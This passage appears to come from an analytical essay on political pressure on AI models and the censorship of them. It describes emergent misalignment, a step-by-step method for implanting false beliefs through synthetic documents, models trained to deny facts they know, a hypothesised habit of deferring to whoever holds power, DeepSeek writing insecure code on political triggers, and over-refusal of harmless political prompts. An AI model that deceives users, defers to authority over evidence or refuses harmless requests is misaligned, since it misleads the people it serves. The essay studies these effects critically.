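Open refusal is the clearest case of a political demand that doesn't damage calibration. In the earlier example of 100 questions, refusing 20 of them left the calibration error at zero. That result depends partly on how researchers count refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. If the 100 questions each had four options, the lost answers would raise the Brier score from 0.149 to 0.177 under this rule. The calibration error would still be zero, since random guesses among four options are right 25% of the time.

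But political training doesn't always produce refusals. On the 90 questions in the study of censored models, Qwen3-32B refused about 6% of the time, and about 37% of its replies contradicted at least one known fact. These rates would be different on other questions, but a defence of open refusal doesn't justify false replies.

A demand to acknowledge uncertainty, like the one in Executive Order 14319, could improve calibration, since most evidence suggests that models are overconfident. Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to implement such a demand. A test would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 90% confident, then give one point for a right answer, subtract nine for a wrong one and give nothing for "I don't know". Answering would then raise the model's expected score only if its chance of being right was above 90%. A government buyer could use the same scoring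 without taking a position on the answers.

A simple order to hedge more would be less useful. When Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models stated 34% confidence and the true probability was about 10%, so more hedging would have helped. But most models were already underconfident on easy questions about science and reading, and hedging more on those would have made their calibration worse.

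Outside pressure might also correct a developer's own bias. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of a group of political claims, but only 70% of them are true, perhaps because its developer's staff and raters share the same politics. A government demand for balance with *q* = 0.5 and λ = 1 would move the model's reports to 70% and reduce the expected squared error by 0.04, even if the government didn't care about calibration.

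This could happen, so the third premise can be true without the conclusion following. But the correction depends on luck. If 90% of the claims were true, the same demand would do equal damage in the other direction. Political pressure would improve calibration overall only if officials mostly picked topics on which the model was overconfident and shifted its confidence by about the right amount. A developer that measured its model's calibration topic by topic could find and fix the same bias without an official value.

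### A test that could settle it

A researcher could test the argument on a model with public weights.

1. Write 600 short political claims that are clearly true or clearly false. Choose a government whose official position contradicts the evidence on 300 of them and agrees with it on the other 300. Add 600 non-political claims to which the model gives similar confidence.
2. Ask the model how likely each claim is to be true, and how likely its opposite is. The two answers should add up to 100%.
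3. Make four copies of the model. Reward one for official answers, one for open refusals and one for giving both sides equal weight. Give the last the same amount of ordinary training. Keep half of the political claims out of the training.
4. Ask all four copies about every claim again. Also show each copy its own statements as if someone else had made them, and ask how likely they are to be true.
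5. Compare the changes in the first three copies with those in the last, separately for each group of claims.

Without the claims on which the government is right, a researcher couldn't tell a model that follows the official position from one that has become less confident about politics in general. Under the formula, if the copy trained on official answers is tested on claims with the same official value, a graph of its new probabilities against the old ones should be a straight line with a slope of 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, a 20-point difference between the old probabilities of two claims would shrink to 10 points.

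| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stated probabilities move towards the official values, but judgments of the same statements from "someone else" do not | The model has lost honesty and calibration but kept its knowledge |
| Both move towards the official values | Training has changed the knowledge as well |
| The model refuses more, but its other probabilities match those of the ordinary copy | The demand has left calibration intact |
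| All four copies change by the same amount | Ordinary post-training is the cause |

The experiment would not need to be very large, because it compares the same claims before and after training. If the change in stated probability varied between claims with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 300 claims would have a standard error of about 0.017. A shift of 0.05 would be detectable, although it would not show up in an overall calibration score. The researcher should repeat the training several times, since a single run can produce an unusual model.

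A cheaper version could use existing models. Alibaba has published Qwen3 models from before and after post-training, so a researcher could measure how much the calibration error grew on censored topics and on equally difficult uncensored ones. If it grew by 0.25 on the censored topics and 0.10 on the others, the restrictions could account for at most about 0.15. This comparison would miss any effect of state media in the first stage of training, and it couldn't separate the effect of political training from that of anything else Alibaba did differently on those topics. But it would provide a first estimate of an effect that so far is supported by a formula and indirect evidence.

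## How a change to one norm can spread or persist

The evidence so far concerns the topics that a political demand covers. A demand could also change a model's answers on other topics, or influence later models after the government has dropped it. This kind of value drift could happen in four ways:

- **Generalisation.** Training on one topic changes the model's behaviour on others.
- **Altered belief.** The model comes to treat an official falsehood as true.
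- **Inheritance.** A new model picks up the norm from its training data or from an older model.
- **Repeated revision.** After several conflicting demands, the model learns to give whatever answer the current authority wants.

### Generalisation from one topic to others

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated the experiment with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong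 advice.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. This experiment is closer to how political pressure would work, because a line in the guidelines for judging answers also affects a model only by raising or lowering the scores its answers get.

The researchers traced the effect to patterns of internal activity associated with unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that similar training strengthened patterns related to deception and manipulation in four open models. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow training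 spreads so widely. The effect is also uneven across questions, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

Official answers are rarely malicious, so training on harmless falsehoods is a better comparison. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and to over 60% after training on the worst. The trained model gave wrong answers when responding in its own words, but it still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

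The researchers then changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts on which the model strongly preferred the true version. They produced two sets of false training answers. For one, they told the model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave it a detailed account of a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, so both sets of answers asserted the same thing.

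The answers produced by simple instruction caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on them, misalignment increased with how strongly the model's internal activity still favoured the truth. The correlation was 0.96 after excluding a fact about Pluto that didn't fit the pattern.

Whether official falsehoods would have the same effect therefore probably depends on how the model is trained on them. If post-training rewards the model for denying something it has already learned, the case resembles simple instruction. Censored Qwen models may be an example, since Casademunt and colleagues found that they can recognise many of their own false answers as false. If the model is trained on a consistent and detailed version of the official story, the case is more like the account of another world, and the damage should spread less.

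No one appears to have tested this directly with political falsehoods. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list censorship as a subject for future work and point out that training a model to withhold information differs from training it to contradict what it has learned. They tested only Qwen and Gemma models, with one training method.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice made it less honest, lowering its score on MASK, the test of lying under pressure, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

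### Insecure code for Tibet

The closest evidence from a commercial model is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, with and without irrelevant details about the customer. The replies contained vulnerable code 19% of the time without those details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

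CrowdStrike sent each task five times, so the increase amounts to about 20 of 250 replies. It tested 121 combinations of details, and a few would look bad by chance, but it found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The company suggested that pro-government training might have taught the model negative associations with these names, which would be a form of emergent misalignment, but said it didn't have enough information to establish the cause.

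One of its own results makes that explanation less likely. A smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 showed the same bias, often more strongly. But Naseh and colleagues found that R1's distilled models had lost almost all of R1's censorship. If censorship training caused the insecure code, one would expect the bias to weaken along with the censorship.

A general reason to doubt that political training causes broad misalignment in ordinary products is that most of the experiments trained models only on wrong answers, whereas a commercial developer mixes a few restricted topics with a huge amount of ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the proportion of wrong answers, and that training on 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

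Retraining on good examples may only hide the problem, though. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite experiments by Dubiński and others in which retrained models passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their original training. A model with a political version of this problem would misbehave only when someone asked it about politics.

### Falsehoods that a model accepts as true

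In *Knowingly Wrong*, the models that accepted a falsehood most fully were the least misaligned. But a model that accepts a falsehood is harder to correct. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to measure how deeply false facts can sink in. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true.
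2. Have a language model write about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. Mix them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Train an existing chatbot further on the mixture.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision in 2022 not to join another tour. Others were absurd, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance.

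The implanted facts affected related tasks as well as direct answers. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F also used the wrong temperature in tasks such as writing software for a smart oven. Most of the false facts also persisted when the researchers told the models that their recent training had been false, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the facts over four turns. The models usually kept defending the facts and sometimes tried to persuade Claude that they were true. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of extra reasoning made little difference.

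The models held the absurd facts less firmly. A model would use the false law of gravity to solve a physics problem, then identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Putting false facts in the prompt also worked less well, as the models used them but often gave them up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models trained to accept facts supplied in a prompt still held them less firmly than models trained on documents about those facts.

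Official falsehoods about recent history often contradict the records without contradicting anything basic about the world. Slocum and colleagues could implant this kind of falsehood most deeply. They also trained a detector on the internal activity of a smaller model to separate its false facts from its true ones. The detector missed three of the five false facts about events that the original training data covered, and all of those about later events.

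This creates a trade-off for a developer whose model must give official answers. If the true answer remains in the model after training, the training is more likely to damage its behaviour elsewhere, but researchers can recover the truth, as they did with Qwen3. If the falsehood replaces the true answer, there may be less damage elsewhere, but the model can no longer detect the error. Screening the training data for harmful content wouldn't help much in either case. In *Knowingly Wrong*, a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any set of false answers.

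The experiments give little evidence of how long such beliefs last. Slocum and colleagues tested the beliefs against argument and extra reasoning, but not against months of further training on accurate documents. Their synthetic documents also agreed with one another, whereas a model that learns about a real massacre has usually been trained on witnesses' accounts as well as denials. They implanted facts rather than norms, and they acknowledge that value judgments, or whole systems of connected beliefs, might behave differently.

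### Inheritance through data and weights

Governments don't need to write synthetic documents, because state media already produce consistent accounts in large numbers. Waight and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 2 further on three kinds of text: news that the Chinese state had scripted, other state-controlled news about the same subjects and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web pages. All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

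They also looked for signs of this influence in commercial models. Some could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media, so their training data probably included those phrases. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time when the questions were about China, and about 50% of the time when they weren't. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly at home, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to governments with more control over the media.

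The argument is weakest where it moves from Llama 2 to commercial models, because outsiders don't know what data those models learned from. People writing in Chinese may also be more favourable to China's government for reasons other than state media. Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations, and base their conclusion on how well their six studies fit together.

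Developers can't solve the problem just by blocking official websites. Only 12% of the documents that matched state media in the public training collection came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. The problem may be worst in languages with little other material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Someone who asks in Uyghur about policy in Xinjiang may therefore get an answer that depends heavily on the Chinese government's account, even if the model's developer has never dealt with that government.

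A norm can also pass directly from one model to another, because every copy of a model's weights carries the same restrictions. Liu and colleagues point out that this includes versions that someone trains further. Such training can weaken a restriction, but a company that builds on the model can check for this only if it knows about the restriction. Distillation is less predictable, since the smaller models distilled from R1 lost the censorship but kept the tendency to write insecure code.

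### When an official source changes its claim

If a model inherits its answers from a trusted source, those answers can also change when the source revises its position. For years the CDC's website stated that research showed "no link" between vaccines and autism, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). On 19 November 2025 the agency changed this to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism. Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* reported that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said he had personally ordered the change.

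The evidence had not shifted toward a link between vaccines and autism. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* describes a Danish study of more than 1.2 million children, published that July, which found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. Current officials and former CDC leaders said the agency's career staff had not been involved in the revision.

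The page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but with an asterisk. A footnote explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator whose support Kennedy had needed to become health secretary. By July 2026 the page had changed again, and Cassidy said he would support the nominee for CDC director (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*). The page still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based. In August, Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*). This is a clear case of political negotiation settling a factual statement.

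A developer that treats the CDC as a reliable source could pass on the new wording without deciding to. The revised page would enter the next collection of training data, and raters might use it to check answers. Waight and colleagues found signs that health agencies can influence models in this way in a small additional study of national vaccine schedules. But the training data would also include decades of published research and many copies of the old statement, and no public test appears to show that the revision has changed a commercial model's answer.

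Chatbots that look up their answers are more exposed. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) notes that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs. A system like this can presumably give a different answer as soon as a source page changes, without retraining.

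### Successive, conflicting demands

A model might also learn a more general habit from a series of political demands: finding out who is in charge and agreeing with them. This is a hypothesis that no experiment appears to have tested.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 political claims and rewards it for giving the official answer. Government A contradicts the evidence on 20 of them. Government B, which replaces Government A, accepts the evidence on those 20 but contradicts it on 20 others. The table shows how many rewards three strategies would earn.

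| Strategy | Under government A | Under government B, before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 80 | 80 |
| Repeat government A's answers | 100 | 60 |
| Give the current government's answers | 100 | 100 |

Under government A, the last two strategies get the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other. Their rewards differ only when the government changes. A model trained on a single demand might therefore learn a list of answers, while one trained on several conflicting demands could learn to defer to whoever holds power.

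A model's habit of deferring to the government would be hard to remove. If a later government's positions all matched the evidence, deferring to it would earn the same reward as following the evidence, so training would not correct the habit. The model would look truthful until a less scrupulous government took over.

Two results make this more plausible. Wang and colleagues' experiment with o3-mini showed that simple rewards can produce a broad tendency, not just a set of learned answers. Waight and colleagues found differences between languages, which show that the same model can give different political answers in different contexts, although they don't show that it tracks who is in power.

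The main objection is that the strategy needs conditions that may be rare. The model must be able to tell which government is in power and what it wants, perhaps from a date or a system prompt. Developers could also retrain the model on government B's answers, and a new list would then earn all 100 rewards. Deference has an advantage only if training mixes demands from different periods or the model has to answer questions it hasn't seen. If developers build each new model from scratch, old demands can reach it only through reused training examples, judging guidelines and text from earlier models.

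A researcher could test for deference by changing only the date or the government named in a prompt and checking whether the model's factual answers change. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment that varied the place instead of the government.

### Comparing one version with the next

Published scores show large political changes between versions of a model, such as Grok's sharp fall on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Even if the same grader had scored both versions, the results couldn't show what caused the fall, because xAI could have changed Grok's training data, post-training or published instructions.

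The size of a model can affect its political answers. In Waight and colleagues' study, AI judges rated Claude Sonnet's Chinese answers about China as more favourable to the government than its English ones 69% of the time. For Claude Opus, a larger model from the same company, the figure was 88%. GPT-4o also showed a larger gap between the two languages than GPT-3.5. If a developer replaced a small model with a large one, the political answers might shift without anyone intending it or any government requesting it.

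Liu and colleagues avoided a similar problem by comparing each model with itself. That doesn't work for successive versions, because the model itself changes. The best substitute would be to test copies saved between stages of training, using the same questions, grader and settings each time. Usually only developers have those copies. They could check whether a shift appeared after the first stage of training, which would suggest that the data caused it, or after post-training, which would suggest that the rewards did.

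### Correction and drift

Supporters of political pressure on developers could object that much of it is democracy working properly. Nobody elected the employees who write a model's rules, and they can be wrong. When Google's Gemini changed the race of historical figures in images, public criticism pushed Google to fix a real error. If voters elect a government that promises less preachy AI, a developer that changes its model in response is arguably more accountable than one that ignores those voters.

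This is a good argument about values, but not about facts. An elected government has a reasonable claim to decide how its own chatbots should sound or which name for the Gulf of Mexico they should use. A majority can also decide how much risk to accept from a vaccine. But an election can't settle how large that risk is or whether vaccines cause autism.

A change to a factual answer is a correction if the evidence supports it and the same standard would apply whichever side benefited. The CDC's revision fails both tests. On its new page, the CDC discounts studies of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they are not randomised trials, even though such trials would be unethical. By that standard, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer would not be evidence-based either. The CDC is right that studies can't completely rule out a link, but the same is true of almost any possible effect.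 A calibrated answer would state how unlikely the link is instead of presenting it as an open question.

Drift is a separate matter, because a developer or government can openly decide on a bad change, and an improvement can happen by accident.

| Change | Openly decided? | Justified? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer announces that its image model will stop changing the race of historical figures | Yes | Yes, by the historical record | Correction |
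| A government tells its chatbot to use a new official place name | Yes | Yes, as a choice about usage | Legitimate revision |
| The CDC rewrites its page on vaccines and autism | Yes | No | Open, but not a correction |
| A chatbot gradually adopts the CDC's new wording, and its developer doesn't notice | No | No | Drift |
| Better training data gradually makes a model less partisan, and nobody planned it | No | Yes | Drift with a good result |

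A publicly announced correction can also cause drift. Suppose a developer announces that its model will stop lecturing users about politics, but the training also unintentionally makes the model less willing to correct false political claims. Voters may have wanted the first change, but that doesn't make the second legitimate, because nobody proposed it or had a chance to object.

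## Proposals for keeping political restrictions visible and limited

People can object to a political restriction on an AI model only if they know it exists, and a restriction does less harm if it applies only in the country that demanded it. The table compares four proposals.

| Proposal | What it would prevent | Main cost or weakness | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusals that name the law | False and evasive answers | Users still don't get the facts | The developer, and a government willing to tolerate the notice |
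| Restrictions in a country's service, not in the weights | Spread to other countries and later models | A filter is easy to extend | The developer and the government |
| Public logs of government requests and rule changes | Secret compliance | Informal pressure may leave nothing to log | The developer, or a legislature that requires the logs |
| Calibration tests reported topic by topic | Damage hidden in an overall score | Thousands of questions and a trusted answer key | Nobody, if outsiders can question the model |

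### Refusals that name the law

If a law forbids a model to describe an event, the model could tell users so and name the law. Since 2016, websites have had a similar notice, error code 451, for pages that are unavailable for legal reasons. OpenAI has promised notices in ChatGPT about missing information. Sarah Ball, a researcher at LMU Munich, argued in LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) that people should be able to tell when an AI system is withholding something.

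Naming the law behind a refusal would also help users tell political restrictions from ordinary caution. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that both DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political prompts that had negligible malicious intent. A user who gets only "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the cause is a law, a company policy or an unintended effect of training.

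The company's software should add the notice, because a model that writes its own might cite a law that doesn't exist or doesn't apply in the user's country. The notice should identify a specific legal provision. Otherwise, an overcautious company could blame "local law" for refusals that no law requires.

A government that wants people to forget an event has good reason to ban notices that an answer has been restricted, because people who see one learn that there is something to look for. China's 5% limit on refusing certain questions also leaves little room for such notices on subjects like the country's history.

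### Restrictions in the service, not in the weights

A developer can enforce one country's law with a filter or system prompt used only in that country. Liu and colleagues warn that a restriction trained into the weights instead can reappear "wherever the model runs".

Naseh and colleagues provide some evidence that Chinese developers could build less political censorship into their models' weights. They took the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13.4% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers used only prompts that R1 had censored. But the same Chinese company released both models, only a month apart.

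Cost is another argument for filters. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that training a separate model for each region is expensive, so companies may apply the strictest country's rules to all their users. A filter costs much less, so companies can more easily leave the model unrestricted in other countries.

But a government could ask for a new topic to be banned and have the filter block it the same day. People who run the weights on their own machines can also bypass the filter, so a government might insist on retraining. China's 2023 regulation already lists further training as a way to correct illegal output. As Lin notes, outsiders can't tell whether a closed model's behavior comes from its filters or its weights. An auditor would therefore need to test the model with its filters and system prompt switched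 off.

### Public logs

A useful log of government requests to developers would give the date of each request, the government body that made it, the law it cited and the topic. It would also record whether the developer refused or changed a filter, a system prompt or the weights. Google set a precedent by publishing figures on government requests to remove content, which it has done since 2010. A second log would give the reason for each change to the developer's model specification. OpenAI already publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, but readers can't tell who wanted a change by comparing two versions.

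These logs would help researchers distinguish value drift from a deliberate decision and give citizens a specific order to challenge. The vendor disclosures requested under memorandum M-26-04 are a poor substitute because they go to federal buyers, not the public.

The main weakness of logging government requests is that the logs can miss requests made by phone and rule changes a company makes before anyone asks. A government can also forbid a company to publish an order. A legislature could make logging compulsory, but the logs would also expose its own government's requests.

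Someone would also have to check that the logs are complete. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method that could help. It compares the internal activity of two models to find features, or recurring patterns, that only one of them has. In all five tests, the method found a "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lacked.

If researchers compared two versions of the same model, a new political feature with no matching log entry would be a reason to investigate. But one comparison can produce thousands of features, few of them important, and the method can't show whether a developer created a feature on purpose. The researchers have not yet tried the method on the most advanced models.

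### Calibration tests by topic

A restriction on a few topics barely changes a model's overall calibration score, so testers would have to report each topic separately. The margin of error for the share of right answers on a topic is up to about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and up to about 5 points with 400. A report on 30 topics with the smaller margin would need 12,000 questions.

The report should also include refusal rates, because refusals could hide a model's worst answers. It should give the direction of the errors too, so readers can tell ordinary overconfidence from a bias towards one government. Testers should keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

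Outsiders can run these tests without a developer's cooperation, since they can ask a model how confident it is. But the tests require an answer key, and on politically disputed questions somebody has to decide which answers are right.

### Institutions that judge AI falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed standards and institutions for making such decisions. Under its proposed standard, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Nobody would have to prove that a system intended to deceive or that anyone was harmed.

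They preferred to judge truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because a system rewarded in training for stating a falsehood can pass an honesty check by coming to believe it. The later experiments with implanted false facts suggest that this can happen.

Evans and colleagues described three kinds of institution:

- **Certifiers** would test a system before release. They would need full access to it, and a way to ensure that the company releases the same system they tested.
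- **Adjudicators** would rule on individual statements that someone had challenged. They would need records of what the system wrote and in what context, and a way to punish violations.
- **Outside testers** would try to make released systems state falsehoods and publish the results, much as consumer groups test products.

Certification could be voluntary, like a quality label, or compulsory for an app store, an industry or a whole country. Broader rules could do more good, but bad ones would also do more harm.

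The researchers warned that politicians could capture these institutions. A captured certifier could require "brainwashed" systems, and a captured adjudicator could censor individual claims. Politicians might start by appointing sympathetic judges. Later rulings might follow the early ones or rely on AI judges the same institution had approved, so the bias could outlast the politicians who introduced it.

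To reduce this risk, Evans and colleagues suggested basing rulings on outside evidence instead of precedent. They also wanted AI systems to be free to disagree with the adjudicator as long as they said so. A model could state that the adjudicator would probably consider a claim false, then make the claim and give its evidence. This is probably their most useful safeguard, because it would still protect users if the adjudicator were captured, at least until the adjudicator abolished it.

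Another option is to have several institutions, so that no single actor could control what counts as true. But each additional institution is another that someone could capture. A decentralised system modelled on Wikipedia might be harder to capture.

Parts of this plan now exist, but often under government control. China's pre-release tests resemble certification, but they have a pass mark for political content and none for general accuracy. US contracting officers can penalise a vendor for its model's answers, as an adjudicator could, but they work for the government.

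CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is an outside tester of Chinese models, but it does not test for censorship consistently. It measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party narratives, whereas its July 2026 report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, has no section on censorship. As a government body, CAISI also has a stake in the results. University researchers, who have done much of the other testing of Chinese models, are more independent but have no power to make a company change anything.

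### The "censor's toolkit" argument

Ball and political scientist Phil Hackemann ask whether alignment research, which aims to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, is making censorship easier. Their paper won an award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, praised its real-world evidence and noted that it applies to all authorities, not just one country or company.

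The argument has three premises.

1. Alignment methods work for whoever chooses the values. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre.
2. Governments and companies already use these methods for political control. The examples include China's refusal tests and Elon Musk's changes to Grok.
3. The danger is growing, because more people rely on AI for information, a few companies control the leading models, and many governments are becoming more authoritarian. In a survey of six countries that the paper cites, weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

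Ball and Hackemann conclude that better alignment methods also give censors better tools. They count a restriction as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at users' expense. An essay published by Reboot goes further and says that alignment is censorship, though it adds that censorship isn't always objectionable.

The first two premises are well supported, but they don't show how much any particular piece of research helps a censor. Governments can also ban foreign models outright, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. The concern is more serious for research that makes filters more precise, because users will notice a crude filter that blocks travel advice about the Great Wall but might not notice a precise one.

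Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because unaligned systems can cause serious harm. They recommend giving independent auditors access to developers' methods and data, and building tests of political suppression that cover many countries and don't need a developer's help. They also want better education for users, franker discussion of misuse in research papers, and competition between many models, though competition would do little for people whose government blocks the alternatives.

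One reply is that the same research also exposes censorship. Casademunt and colleagues tried their best prompting methods on three large censored models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. The methods made all three much more honest without retraining, though they didn't remove every falsehood. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek's written reasoning can contain facts missing from its final answers.

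This is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't refute Ball and Hackemann, because the same tool can expose censorship or strengthen it. When the researchers in Anthropic's project weakened the party-alignment feature, Qwen became willing to discuss the Tiananmen massacre. When they strengthened it, the model produced strongly pro-government statements. A censor could also use Casademunt and colleagues' prompts to find what a model still reveals and train it not to. Censorship also affects everyone who uses an app, while exposing it takes expertise and sometimes access to the weights.

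### One order to deny an event

Suppose a government orders a developer to make its model deny that soldiers shot striking miners in 1987, even though court records and photographs document the shootings. The developer offers the model in many countries and publishes its weights. The table shows what would happen under each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Users at home | Users abroad | Later developers |
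|---|---|---|---|
| None; the denial is in the weights | A denial | Often the same denial | Weights with a hidden falsehood |
| Open refusal, trained into the weights | A notice naming the law | The same notice, although the law doesn't apply to them | Weights with a visible restriction |
| Denial only in the home country's system prompt | A denial | The facts | Unrestricted weights |
| Public log; the denial is in the weights | A denial, but they can look up the order | The same | A warning of exactly what to test and correct |
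| Calibration by topic; the denial is in the weights | A denial, but poor published scores on the country's history | The same | A warning about the topic, but not its cause |
| Independent adjudicator; the denial is in the weights | A denial, with a public ruling against it if the government allows one | A denial, with a public ruling against it | A ruling that identifies the falsehood |
| Open refusal, only in the home country's service | A notice naming the law | The facts | Unrestricted weights |

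The first row resembles what already happens. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security, a Chinese model denies the Tiananmen massacre even when people run it on their own machines. Users abroad can also get official answers about other countries' history. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes Estonian tests in which DeepSeek gave vague answers about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

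Developers who build on a restricted model can't be sure which restrictions their own model will inherit. CTGT's distilled model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship, but Semafor notes that the study covered only one pair of models. Casademunt and colleagues cite other research in which refusals favouring the party persisted even in "decensored" versions of models. With a log, developers would at least know to check their model's answers about 1987.

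If the government controlled the adjudicator, it would rule against the true account. A right to dissent would matter most then, because it would let the model report the ruling and still describe the court records.

The safeguard in the last row gives better results than any other single safeguard, and a public log would improve it further. But a developer that only shows a notice is still disobeying an order to deny the shootings. The government might accept a refusal to answer, or it might block the service. If it blocks the service, people in that country would lose accurate answers on every other subject, and some would switch to a domestic model that denies the shootings. The developer could avoid a block by putting the denial in the system prompt used in that country. This would protect users elsewhere but not the people the government wants to mislead, so a developer that refuses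 to lie to them has to be prepared to leave the country.
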